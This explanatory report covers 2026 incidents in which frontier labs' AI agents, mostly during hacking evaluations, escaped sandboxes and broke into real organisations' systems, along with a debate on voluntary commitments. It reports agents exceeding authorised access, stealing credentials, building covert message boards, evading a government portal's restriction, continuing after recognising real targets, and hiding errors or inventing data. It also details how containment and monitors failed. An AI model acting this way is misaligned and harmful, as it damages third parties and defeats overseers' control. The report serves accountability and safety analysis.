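# Criticism of frontier AI labs after security incidents, and whether voluntary commitments reduce cyber risk

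## What cyber risks do frontier AI labs create, and what is a voluntary commitment?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, an online host of AI models and datasets. The breach started a dispute about whether the companies that build the most capable AI do enough to keep it from harming others.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the worry that test environments and internal safeguards may not keep pace with models that find and exploit security weaknesses on their own. Much of the argument since then has been about the companies' promises on how they would handle security, which they had been making to governments and the public for years, mostly without any law that required them to.

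### Labs, weights and agents

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, so a model can stop being a frontier model when more capable ones appear. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on large AI developers, uses a numerical threshold instead. It covers models whose training takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later rounds of training, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Computing power is easy to measure, but *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the labs' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, notes that it is only a rough guide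 to danger.

Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, called model weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Copying this file costs almost nothing, even though training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, where the lab can't filter their requests or close their account. Some protections are trained into the weights themselves, but a determined person with a copy can often remove them through further training.

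A model on its own only produces output, such as text. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a store of notes, and run in a loop: it plans a step, takes it, reads the result and plans the next one, often for hours and with little supervision. This matters for security because an agent can run a harmful command that it writes, while a chatbot needs a person to run it.

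### Why labs test whether their models can hack

Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the goal is to repair the flaw or to break in through it, so a model that is good at one is also good at the other. Before selling access to a model to millions of people, a lab measures this skill with a capability evaluation, which is a test of what the model can do. Here, the evaluation mostly tests whether the model can break into computer systems.

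Labs are supposed to base decisions on the results. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a frontier safety framework, a policy that names the capabilities the lab considers dangerous and the protections it will apply in response. These policies have converged on two thresholds for cyberattacks: a model that gives people with little expertise significant help in a sophisticated attack, and a model that can carry out an entire attack with no human involved. The Forum concedes that "significant" has no agreed meaning, so labs must still use considerable judgement after they have the scores.

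Some evaluations are quizzes or short puzzles, while more ambitious ones use a cyber range, a simulated network that the agent has to work its way through. The UK government's AI Security Institute built two ranges for *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*: a corporate network that takes 32 steps to defeat and an industrial control system that takes seven. It tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and newer generations got further than older ones. Performance also rose with the computing power available for each attempt, by a roughly fixed amount each time that computing power was multiplied by a given factor, and the researchers saw no levelling off. A lab that tests with little computing power can therefore underestimate what a well-funded user will get out of the same model.

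A good score also doesn't translate directly into real break-ins. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many ranges have no defenders, that testers tell the agent exactly what to target, and that a model may have seen published solutions to a puzzle during training. These flaws tend to raise scores. Weak tools or unclear instructions lower them, so a failed attempt may show only that the tester prompted the model poorly. Testers therefore try to bring out the model's full ability, including by giving it professional hacking tools.

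It also includes switching some of the safeguards off. Safeguards are the filters, training and monitoring that stop a model from doing harmful things or alert staff when it does. With all of them running, a low score could mean that the model cannot do the task, that it refused, or that a filter blocked it. Developers therefore often test before they apply safeguards to find the upper limit of the model's capability, again afterwards to see how much the safeguards help, and once more close to release in case later training has changed the results. OpenAI (2026) said it ran the July test with models less inclined to refuse, and without the filters that block high-risk cyber activity for ordinary customers, to find this upper limit.

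This argument about measurement is sound for safeguards that change the score. It does not clearly apply to an alarm that alerts staff when the model does something odd, since an alarm can go off without affecting the result.

Without refusals and filters, containment depends mostly on the sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep a program's actions from reaching other systems. This works well for most software, which doesn't try to escape. In a cyber evaluation, however, the tester instructs a model to defeat computer defences while relying on computer defences to contain it. A completely sealed sandbox would be safer, but an agent with no connections can do less, so testers would learn little about what it could do outside. The lab has to decide how much containment to give up for a more realistic test.

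### Theft, misuse and the labs' own accidents

"AI labs have a cybersecurity problem" can mean at least three things, and people in this debate slide between them.

One risk is theft. For example, an employee might copy a model's weights to a private drive and sell them to a foreign government. Customer records and research secrets are targets too, but the weights get most of the attention because they carry the model's full ability. The American research institute RAND (2024) counted 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and sorted possible attackers into five classes, from amateurs on a small budget to the best-resourced states. For one of these attacks, RAND estimated an amateur's chance of success at below 20 percent and a top state's at above 80 percent. Because security depends so much on the attacker, RAND also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each a set of protections meant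 to stop one class of attacker.

Cyber risk can also mean misuse by customers, as when a criminal gang pays for an ordinary account and has the model write the code for a break-in. Nothing has left the lab in this case, so the relevant protections are refusals, filters, checks on who is buying, and staff who notice suspicious use and close accounts.

Cyber risk can also mean damage that a lab's own models do during training or testing, without a thief or malicious customer, as in the Hugging Face breach. Protection depends on the sandbox, monitoring, and someone on duty having the authority to stop the test.

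The last of these was known before 2026. In 2023, the UK government warned that developing a high-risk system could itself lead to harm if the system leaked, was stolen, or did damage while in use inside the company. But much security writing has focused on the other two. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* covers protecting frontier models from theft, loss, misuse and exploitation, and hardly addresses the security of other people's computers. The Forum's later report on cyber risk notes that some labs' frameworks separate deliberate misuse from unintentional hazards, but its chapter on protections concentrates on misuse and fully automated attacks.

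These risks overlap. Someone who steals a model's weights can misuse the model as a customer could, but the lab cannot ban them. Strict limits on what may leave a lab's network make it harder both for a spy to steal the weights and for an agent to escape. Still, evidence about one risk is usually weak evidence about the others. A lab could protect its weights from a capable state and, in the same week, fail to keep a test agent off the internet. Customer filters also do nothing in a test that runs with them turned off. A company therefore doesn't answer criticism of its testing by pointing to its filters, and a critic can't use a testing accident to prove that the weights are easy to steal.

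### Promises, policies, contracts and laws

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise about its conduct that no law requires it to make or keep. The best-known set dates from 2023, when the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies. Apple joined a year later. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities and protecting unreleased model weights.

Voluntary commitments let companies try different ways of meeting them, and the same commitment can apply in countries with very different legal systems. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists their drawbacks: there is no penalty for breaking them, often no one is responsible for checking, and a company may do half of what it announced, or nothing, and still get credit for announcing it.

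Three other arrangements look similar to voluntary commitments, but readers can tell them apart by asking who writes each one, who checks it and what happens when the company falls short.

| Arrangement | Who writes it | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The company, often together with a government or other companies | Often nobody in particular; researchers and journalists work from what the company publishes | Criticism and lost trust |
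| Company's own policy | The company alone | Its own staff and board, plus any outsiders it invites | Whatever the company decides, which may be a new policy |
| Contract | The parties to it | The other party, or an auditor they agree on | Compensation or the end of the deal |
| Law | A legislature | A public authority | Fines or court orders, if the authority acts |

The categories in the table overlap. A policy that a lab publishes is also a kind of promise, and outsiders treat it as one. The Frontier Model Forum mentions that a firm may comply with SOC 2, a common standard for auditing a company's security controls, either by choice or because a contract requires it. Government guidance can also be voluntary. The UK government described its 2023 list of safety practices as a menu and mandated none of them.

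Contracts protect only the parties who sign them, which particularly limits their use in testing accidents. A business customer can demand audits, and compensation if its data leaks. But a company whose servers a lab's agent attacks during a test may never have dealt with the lab, and would have to seek a remedy under general law.

California law blurs the most important distinction in the table, between voluntary commitments and legal obligations. It requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then comply with it. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. Because only large frontier developers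 can face that penalty, the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of a company's yearly revenue.

So the promise has become enforceable, but the company still chooses much of its content. The law requires the framework to address certain subjects, including the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally, but does not specify how strong the protections must be. A lab can change its own rules, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. These frameworks are therefore no longer simply voluntary, at least in California, but they are not regulation in the ordinary sense either.

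### Keeping a promise and preventing a failure

Compliance evidence is evidence about whether labs do what they said they would do. Outcome evidence is about whether keeping those commitments leads to fewer or less harmful security incidents, meaning events in which someone or something accesses, changes, leaks or disrupts systems or data without authorisation. Most of the existing evidence is about compliance, because documents are easier to collect than evidence that a break-in was prevented.

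Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept the eight White House commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and gave a company one point for each indicator on which they found adequate public documentation and zero otherwise. On the security of model weights, 11 of the 16 scored zero. The score measures only what companies have shown publicly, so a zero does not mean that a company left its weights unprotected. Companies have decent reasons not to publish security details that could help attackers, and most of the commitments never required them to publish anything.

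Even perfect information about compliance would not show whether voluntary commitments reduce cyber risk. Testing models for cyber capabilities is one of the things the companies promised the White House, so an evaluator checking compliance would presumably count OpenAI's test in its favour, even though that test caused the damage in the July breach. Conversely, a lab may neglect its defences for years and suffer no harm because no serious attacker has targeted it yet. A company can also keep a commitment without changing anything, if it promised only what it was already doing. Wang and colleagues want companies to report what they did differently because of a commitment, which would at least expose that last case.

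Raw incident counts are an unreliable measure of whether voluntary commitments reduce cyber risk. A lab with good monitoring will discover more of its own failures than a lab with poor monitoring, and so look worse. Models are also getting better at breaking into systems, so incidents could rise even if the commitments were helping. Nobody can observe how the same lab would have fared in the same year without its commitment. Researchers can compare labs that made a commitment with labs that did not, or one lab before and after, but both methods require reasonably complete incident records, and the lab usually holds the records of its internal failures.

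## What happened in the security incidents of 2026?

Outsiders know about the incidents of 2026 largely from accounts that the labs wrote afterwards. The fullest is OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach, published on 26 August 2026, five weeks after the company first acknowledged its part in it. The account corrects some of what people had pieced together in July.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July

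The breach happened during ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find security flaws in software and exploit them. The agents worked in a sandbox without a direct internet connection, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages from outside. According to OpenAI, this server became their main way out of the sandbox.

The first signs appeared during training, weeks before the test. In May, agents that couldn't get the files they needed for their tasks began leaving written requests on the package server, and other agents found the notes and joined in. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet through the server. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using this improvised message board and noticed disallowed internet access. In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention any decision that followed.

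Also on 26 May, more than six weeks before the July breach, OpenAI agents in an unrelated training run used other people's Hugging Face accounts without permission to create files on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the breach.

A clearer warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual network activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the agents using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Nobody had yet noticed that agents had gained administrator rights over the server the day before.

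The run continued for another week, until the agents' activity overloaded the server and it failed late on 4 July. Staff restoring it on 5 July found an unauthorised user account and altered settings, which showed that the agents had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server with tighter limits. OpenAI reported the flaw to the server software's developer on 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

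The repair closed the route the responders knew about. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses failed, as intended. But shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet by a different route.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board, or understand its significance, when they dealt with the compromised server. But staff had seen the board in late May, and responders had described it on 27 June.

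Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the production systems that serve Hugging Face's users. They ran their own commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets and took full control of at least one production machine. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single server to administrator-level access across several connected groups of machines. They also collected credentials for other internal services, including the company's messaging platform, downloaded four private code repositories, and put some private data from datasets on public Hugging Face pages.

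The agents proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but it was never released. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or its products. Agents also entered a system that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal, though Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. They also misused one account on a storage service that OpenAI doesn't name.

Two models took part in the breach, according to OpenAI's report. Earlier accounts had mentioned "several". Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was also selling to customers with more safeguards. Models are easy to confuse with agents, but a lab can run one model as hundreds of agents at once. METR and Redwood Research, independent research groups that investigated the breach, found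 that roughly 700 agents took part, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

The agents broke in because they were looking for the answers to their test. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Hugging Face's investigation fits this explanation. Adrien Carreira, who helped write it up, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped what it could do.

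Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

OpenAI's timeline lists none of the company's own alerts between 5 July and 19 July. The alert on 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, was about agents taking over parts of OpenAI's research systems. That incident involved another unreleased model, which had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between the alert and that response, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's cloud services.

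While cleaning up on 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left on the storage service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of its own breach and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, a day after making the connection and about eight weeks after its staff first saw agents on the internet.

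OpenAI reported that it had stopped all work involving that family of research models by 23 July, but then found another version still running on 29 July.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations that day, after finding runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. By 24 July it had identified three incidents. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, though it could reach only two of them at first, and published its findings on 30 July.

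Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six of these runs, the earliest in April, models broke into the real systems of three organisations. All six took place in environments provided by Irregular, an outside testing contractor. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company knew about the connection.

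The most serious case involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company it was supposed to attack shared a name with a real company's website, and in four runs the model attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on the open internet. The software stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into an application run by another company.

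Claude's written reasoning shows that the models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its targets were real in all four of its runs but never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

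Anthropic argues that its case is quite different from OpenAI's, and the two cases do differ greatly in how the models were isolated. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to defeat controls meant to stop them. Claude used a connection that had been open all along, so checking for internet access before the first run could have exposed the problem. Staff also acted differently in the two cases, although Anthropic doesn't list this difference. OpenAI's staff received warnings and let the tests continue, while Anthropic's staff received none because nobody was watching the logs closely enough to notice the problem.

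Anthropic's other distinctions are weaker. It did find the incidents through a proactive review, as it points out, and neither of the two organisations it first reached had noticed anything. But the review came after OpenAI's announcement and about three months after the earliest of these break-ins. Anthropic also notes that its newest model stopped by itself, but that was a single run, and the company warns against concluding much from it.

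Anthropic's view of the cause has changed. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. By September it attributed the models' behaviour to two kinds of misalignment, according to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*. These were biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still maintained that none of the break-ins would have happened in a properly isolated environment.

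That September statement also disclosed a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system, changed its settings and gained access to someone's personal information. The model had accidentally made its intended target unreachable, which made its task impossible. It tried to quit eight times, but a fault in the set-up prevented this, and it carried on until it reached its usage limit.

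Anthropic found the January incident in August, among test sessions that its first review had missed, CNA reported. The 141,006 runs in that review therefore weren't all the relevant ones. The incident is the earliest known break-in by a lab's model during testing, and it happened about six months before the Hugging Face breach.

### One contractor, four labs

Irregular also ran tests for OpenAI, Meta and Google in which models broke into real systems. The company, based in Tel Aviv and formerly called Pattern Labs, raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*.

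Irregular notified OpenAI of its case on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed it on 4 August. As with Opus 4.7, a model had attacked a real website that had the same name as the fictional target, and had found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular found no effects beyond the site's own data. This case is separate from the Hugging Face breach, which happened in a test that OpenAI ran itself.

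Meta disclosed its case on 5 August, according to a letter from US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) demanding answers from the company. Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave a Meta model internet access, and that the model then exploited a weakness in another organisation's service. Irregular's spokesperson said it was the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had already disclosed and denied that the model had escaped a sandbox, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

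People familiar with the matter told the news site The Information that Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.1, had made changes to the hacked company's internal systems, Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Meta's public description did not mention these changes. If this is accurate, the harm went beyond unauthorised reading.

Google's model Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, before the Hugging Face breach. Google confirmed the break-ins only on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Irregular had told the relevant labs about the breaches in late July. One of the three companies had the same name as the fictional target, and Gemini reached the other two after searching the web for that name.

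Google said it made sure the three companies were informed and that Gemini stopped in each case. It also said the incidents caused no harm and were not misalignment, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Stopping is better than what Opus 4.7 did, but Gemini stopped only after it had gained access to the companies' systems.

*Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the contractor Irregular, traces the problem to a single test scenario. A model had to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company reach data the employee wasn't allowed to see. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and checked that it wasn't already in use, but missed a little-known real domain. The instructions gave the target's location on Irregular's own network, and nearly all the models stayed there. In a handful of runs, models went after the real domain,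 which was poorly protected.

Irregular therefore regards the labs' later disclosures as the same issue Anthropic made public on 30 July. This is convincing for the cases that involved the shared name, but it doesn't fit everything Anthropic described, because Anthropic says each of its three incidents happened in a different fictional scenario. The common factor was an internet connection that the labs hadn't expected.

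Different labs' models took the same test, so some of them probably broke into the same site. Adding up the victims in each lab's disclosure may therefore count one company several times.

Irregular estimates that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, although not all of those runs were Irregular's. Incidents this rare are hard to spot, particularly because the logs of a hacking test are normally full of suspicious activity. The low rate is also only limited reassurance when a contractor runs thousands of simulations for each new model, often within 48 to 72 hours.

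In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute that began on 25 July, models from OpenAI and another lab exceeded their authorisation 19 times. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could fetch tools as a real attacker would. It had told them which networks they could attack, but had not explicitly told them how they could use the internet. Two of the cases involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which registered accounts with real outside services, among other things.

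The institute's monitoring detected this on 28 July, and staff contained it within about an hour. ComplexDiscovery reported that the institute found no real-world harm and said that no model had escaped its sandbox. The agents' attempts had also failed, so quick detection only partly explains why this test did less harm than the others. But this is the only one of these hacking tests in which staff are known to have noticed and stopped the activity within days of the test starting.

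### Incidents outside the hacking tests

All these cases happened in tests where someone had told a model to break into something. OpenAI's agents also got into systems when given much more ordinary instructions.

On 18 June, during an internal evaluation, an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines in Australia. A statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some of the information. The agent got around the restriction, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI and the Australian government both said they had found no sign that the agent had accessed individual patients'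 records.

OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing past model activity for signs of misalignment. It notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security for the government, on 15 September, and the public learned of the breach on 24 September. Reports often mention an 84-day delay in notifying the agency, counted from the date of the breach. OpenAI had known for 30 of those days and said it spent them validating and investigating the facts.

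The government's monitoring also missed the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Three other Australian agencies, one national and two state, may also have been affected, though officials had not confirmed this as of September.

A stronger sandbox might not have prevented the Medicare case, because the agent's task was to find information online. The model violated a restriction, and any monitoring that should have detected this failed.

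On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted with US government websites in ways it had not anticipated. The sites included two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, and the agents also accessed Census Bureau data. OpenAI did not consider any of this a breach, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). That is the company's own assessment, but collecting public data in an unusual way would be much less serious than opening private files.

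On the same day, OpenAI confirmed 53 instances in which its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands*. These users had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data. Earlier that month, Reuters had revealed that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and several other sites, an incident the company had chosen not to disclose, according to CNA.

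OpenAI had published another six cases on 16 September, the oldest from October 2025. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, models in some cases uploaded files to public websites without permission or searched for access keys that other people had exposed. In others, they hid mistakes or invented data, which is bad behaviour but not a security incident in the usual sense.

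Four days later, a research model in training at OpenAI got past network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot outside the company. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and training continued for about two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. OpenAI noticed the problem much sooner than it had in July, but it still could not stop the model promptly. It then paused training on its most capable models.

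### What "tens of thousands" of incidents means

In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. This figure covers much more than break-ins at other organisations. It includes failed as well as successful attempts, and most of the incidents had caused no known real-world harm, according to Tom's Hardware. Some came from tests in which staff were deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

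Tens of thousands of incidents are less surprising given how many runs labs carry out. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* notes that there can be hundreds of thousands of runs, so even a small rate of bad behaviour can produce many incidents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs in one set of tests, which would mean 15,000 attempts in a million runs. But the model could not complete the tasks in those tests without escaping, so the rate in ordinary use could be far lower.

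The total still matters because each attempt shows a model doing something its developer didn't want, and the labs had not published details of most of the attempts. But the total doesn't show how many organisations were broken into. The disclosed cases are better evidence of that, though they are incomplete, since companies found several of them only when they went back through old logs.

The table lists the disclosed cases in rough chronological order. A dash means the accounts above don't give the date or the discoverer.

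| Lab and incident | Date of event | Date of discovery | Who discovered it | Date of disclosure | Harm known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: six cases of unexpected behaviour | From October 2025 | — | OpenAI | 16 September | Files uploaded to public sites; concealed errors and invented data |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Anthropic | 9 September | Break-in at a third party; access to one person's information |
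| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic | 30 July | Stolen credentials; access to several hundred rows of live data; harmful software run on 15 systems |
| Google: three companies | May | By late July | Irregular | 18 September | Break-ins at three companies; Google says no harm resulted |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | OpenAI | 24 September, by the Australian government | Non-public files opened and files written; no patient records known to be affected |
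| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July; link to OpenAI found on 20 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI and Hugging Face made the link | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | Control of production machines; stolen credentials, private data and four code repositories |
| OpenAI: its own research systems | 19 July | 19 July | OpenAI | 26 August, in full | 956 stored secrets read |
| OpenAI: Irregular test | — | By 29 July | Irregular | 4 August | Break-in at one website |
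| Meta: Irregular test | — | By late July | Irregular | 5 August | Break-in at one company; internal systems reportedly changed |
| OpenAI and another lab: UK AI Security Institute test | From 25 July | 28 July | AI Security Institute | By 4 August | None found |
| OpenAI: German-language wiki and other sites | — | — | — | Around the start of September, by Reuters | Hijacked websites |
| OpenAI: US government websites | — | — | OpenAI | 25 September | OpenAI says there was no breach |
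| OpenAI: ChatGPT users' images | — | — | OpenAI | 25 September | 53 instances of user images posted online |
| OpenAI: model in training | 20 September | 20 September, within 15 minutes | OpenAI | Late September | Unauthorised contact with an outside chatbot; no harm known |

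## What do security researchers say the labs got wrong?

Most security researchers who commented on the incidents saw old mistakes in them. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said many people in the field would regard Anthropic's lapses as "sloppy". Security companies routinely test dangerous software in sandboxes and have to make sure the sandboxes work, he told Bloomberg's Gallagher, Manson and Robertson. A mainstream security firm that made similar mistakes could face lawsuits and possibly regulatory action.

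"Sloppy" covers several separate complaints, though. The labs have decent answers to some of them and almost none to others.

### Isolation and shared credentials

The most common complaint about OpenAI is that its test environment was never really isolated. Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian summary of reporting by TechCrunch, includes several versions of this complaint. Dan Guido, founder of the security research firm Trail of Bits, described a containment failure while protections were switched off. Security researcher Martin Boone would have expected the environment to have no physical connection to the internet. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos made the same point in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*.

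OpenAI's agents were indirectly connected to the internet through the package server. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that access to that server alone meant the environment wasn't sealed. Khlaaf used to audit systems of the kind found in nuclear plants, where operators often physically disconnect such systems from the internet.

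OpenAI replies that some of its research runs needed packages or web browsing, and that it balanced security against usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time. It had also tested the sandbox. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the package server, for which no fix existed yet.

That is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI forgot an update, but a weaker one to criticism of the design. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) sets out that criticism most fully. Horatau, a security engineer, points out that people who build modern sandboxes, such as the ones in web browsers, assume that someone will eventually break them, so they add further barriers and alarms to limit the damage. OpenAI put one server within reach of every agent and connected that server to the internet, so flaws in a single program were enough to open a way out.

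Many of the agents also logged in to the server with the same credentials, so the server couldn't tell them apart, and any agent could read what another had written. Agents therefore didn't need to exploit a flaw to build the message board where they shared their discoveries, as OpenAI acknowledges. The company removed the shared credentials from new runs in early July, but agents had built another message board by 8 July.

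Some of the later damage didn't depend on unknown flaws either. When agents took over parts of OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July, they exploited a weakness that was already public. They also used key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the package server that anyone in the environment could read.

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents never needed access to the package server. A person or a separate agent could have fetched the packages and put them somewhere the test agents could read but not write. This would have removed both the message board and the route to the internet, though it would presumably have slowed the tests. OpenAI removed the package server from this research environment after the breach.

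Some people at OpenAI understood the danger. On 1 July, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj told a conference that an overzealous model might try to take control of the machine it was running on. The Stack reported that his talk was about isolating each sandbox more strongly. But the weak point turned out to be the server that all the sandboxes shared.

### Who was watching

Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, called the breaches "negligence" because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic initially detected its own. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, described "a total lack of oversight" at OpenAI. Keirstead thought the only monitoring of the environment was a recording of the models' output.

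OpenAI's August account shows that this criticism goes too far. Its security tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but it had no live monitoring of these agents' reasoning and actions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already ran such monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. Anthropic had a similar gap. It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it only ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

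Both labs say they lowered safeguards to measure what the models could really do. That doesn't justify running the tests without alarms. The labs have more or less conceded this, since they now require live monitoring of cyber evaluations while still testing models without the customer filters.

OpenAI also argues that the safeguards on its customers' models would have flagged the behaviour. In experiments after the breach, it found that models were more than 100 times less likely to attack outside their task when they had ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI tried. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

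This is useful evidence about the risk to ordinary customers. It is also awkward for OpenAI, because the company had protections that might have stopped the breach and hadn't applied them to its most dangerous tests. The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI designed them after it knew what had happened. For its review of old runs, it had improved its monitors specifically to recognise the behaviours in this incident, so they will detect those behaviours better than unfamiliar ones.

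There is a more charitable explanation for the silence. Willison (2026), a software developer who followed the incident closely, passed on Martin Alderson's suggestion that OpenAI was probably running a huge number of benchmarks at once. In August, Willison added that a lab could plausibly fail to notice a tiny fraction of its agents leaving each other messages in filenames. I see no reason to doubt this explanation for early May, but it can't explain what happened on 27 June.

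### The decision to carry on

The 27 June alarm worked, and responders traced it to the right test, but the on-call staff let the test continue. OpenAI also restarted its cyber evaluations two days after finding that agents had taken control of the package server.

This is the most damaging of the engineers' criticisms, because better technology would not have helped.

Other reports suggest that the warnings began earlier. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. According to The Stack, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had been warned that its training methods could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* cites a Reuters source who said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. These claims come from unnamed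 people, so they are weaker evidence than the June alert, which OpenAI describes in its own account.

Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, argues in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) that OpenAI relied on a risk judgement made at the start of the test. His explanation doesn't assume that anyone was reckless. A long task can become more dangerous as the agent acquires new abilities, so people should reconsider after each change whether the task should continue. By 27 June, the agents had an unintended way to pool their discoveries.

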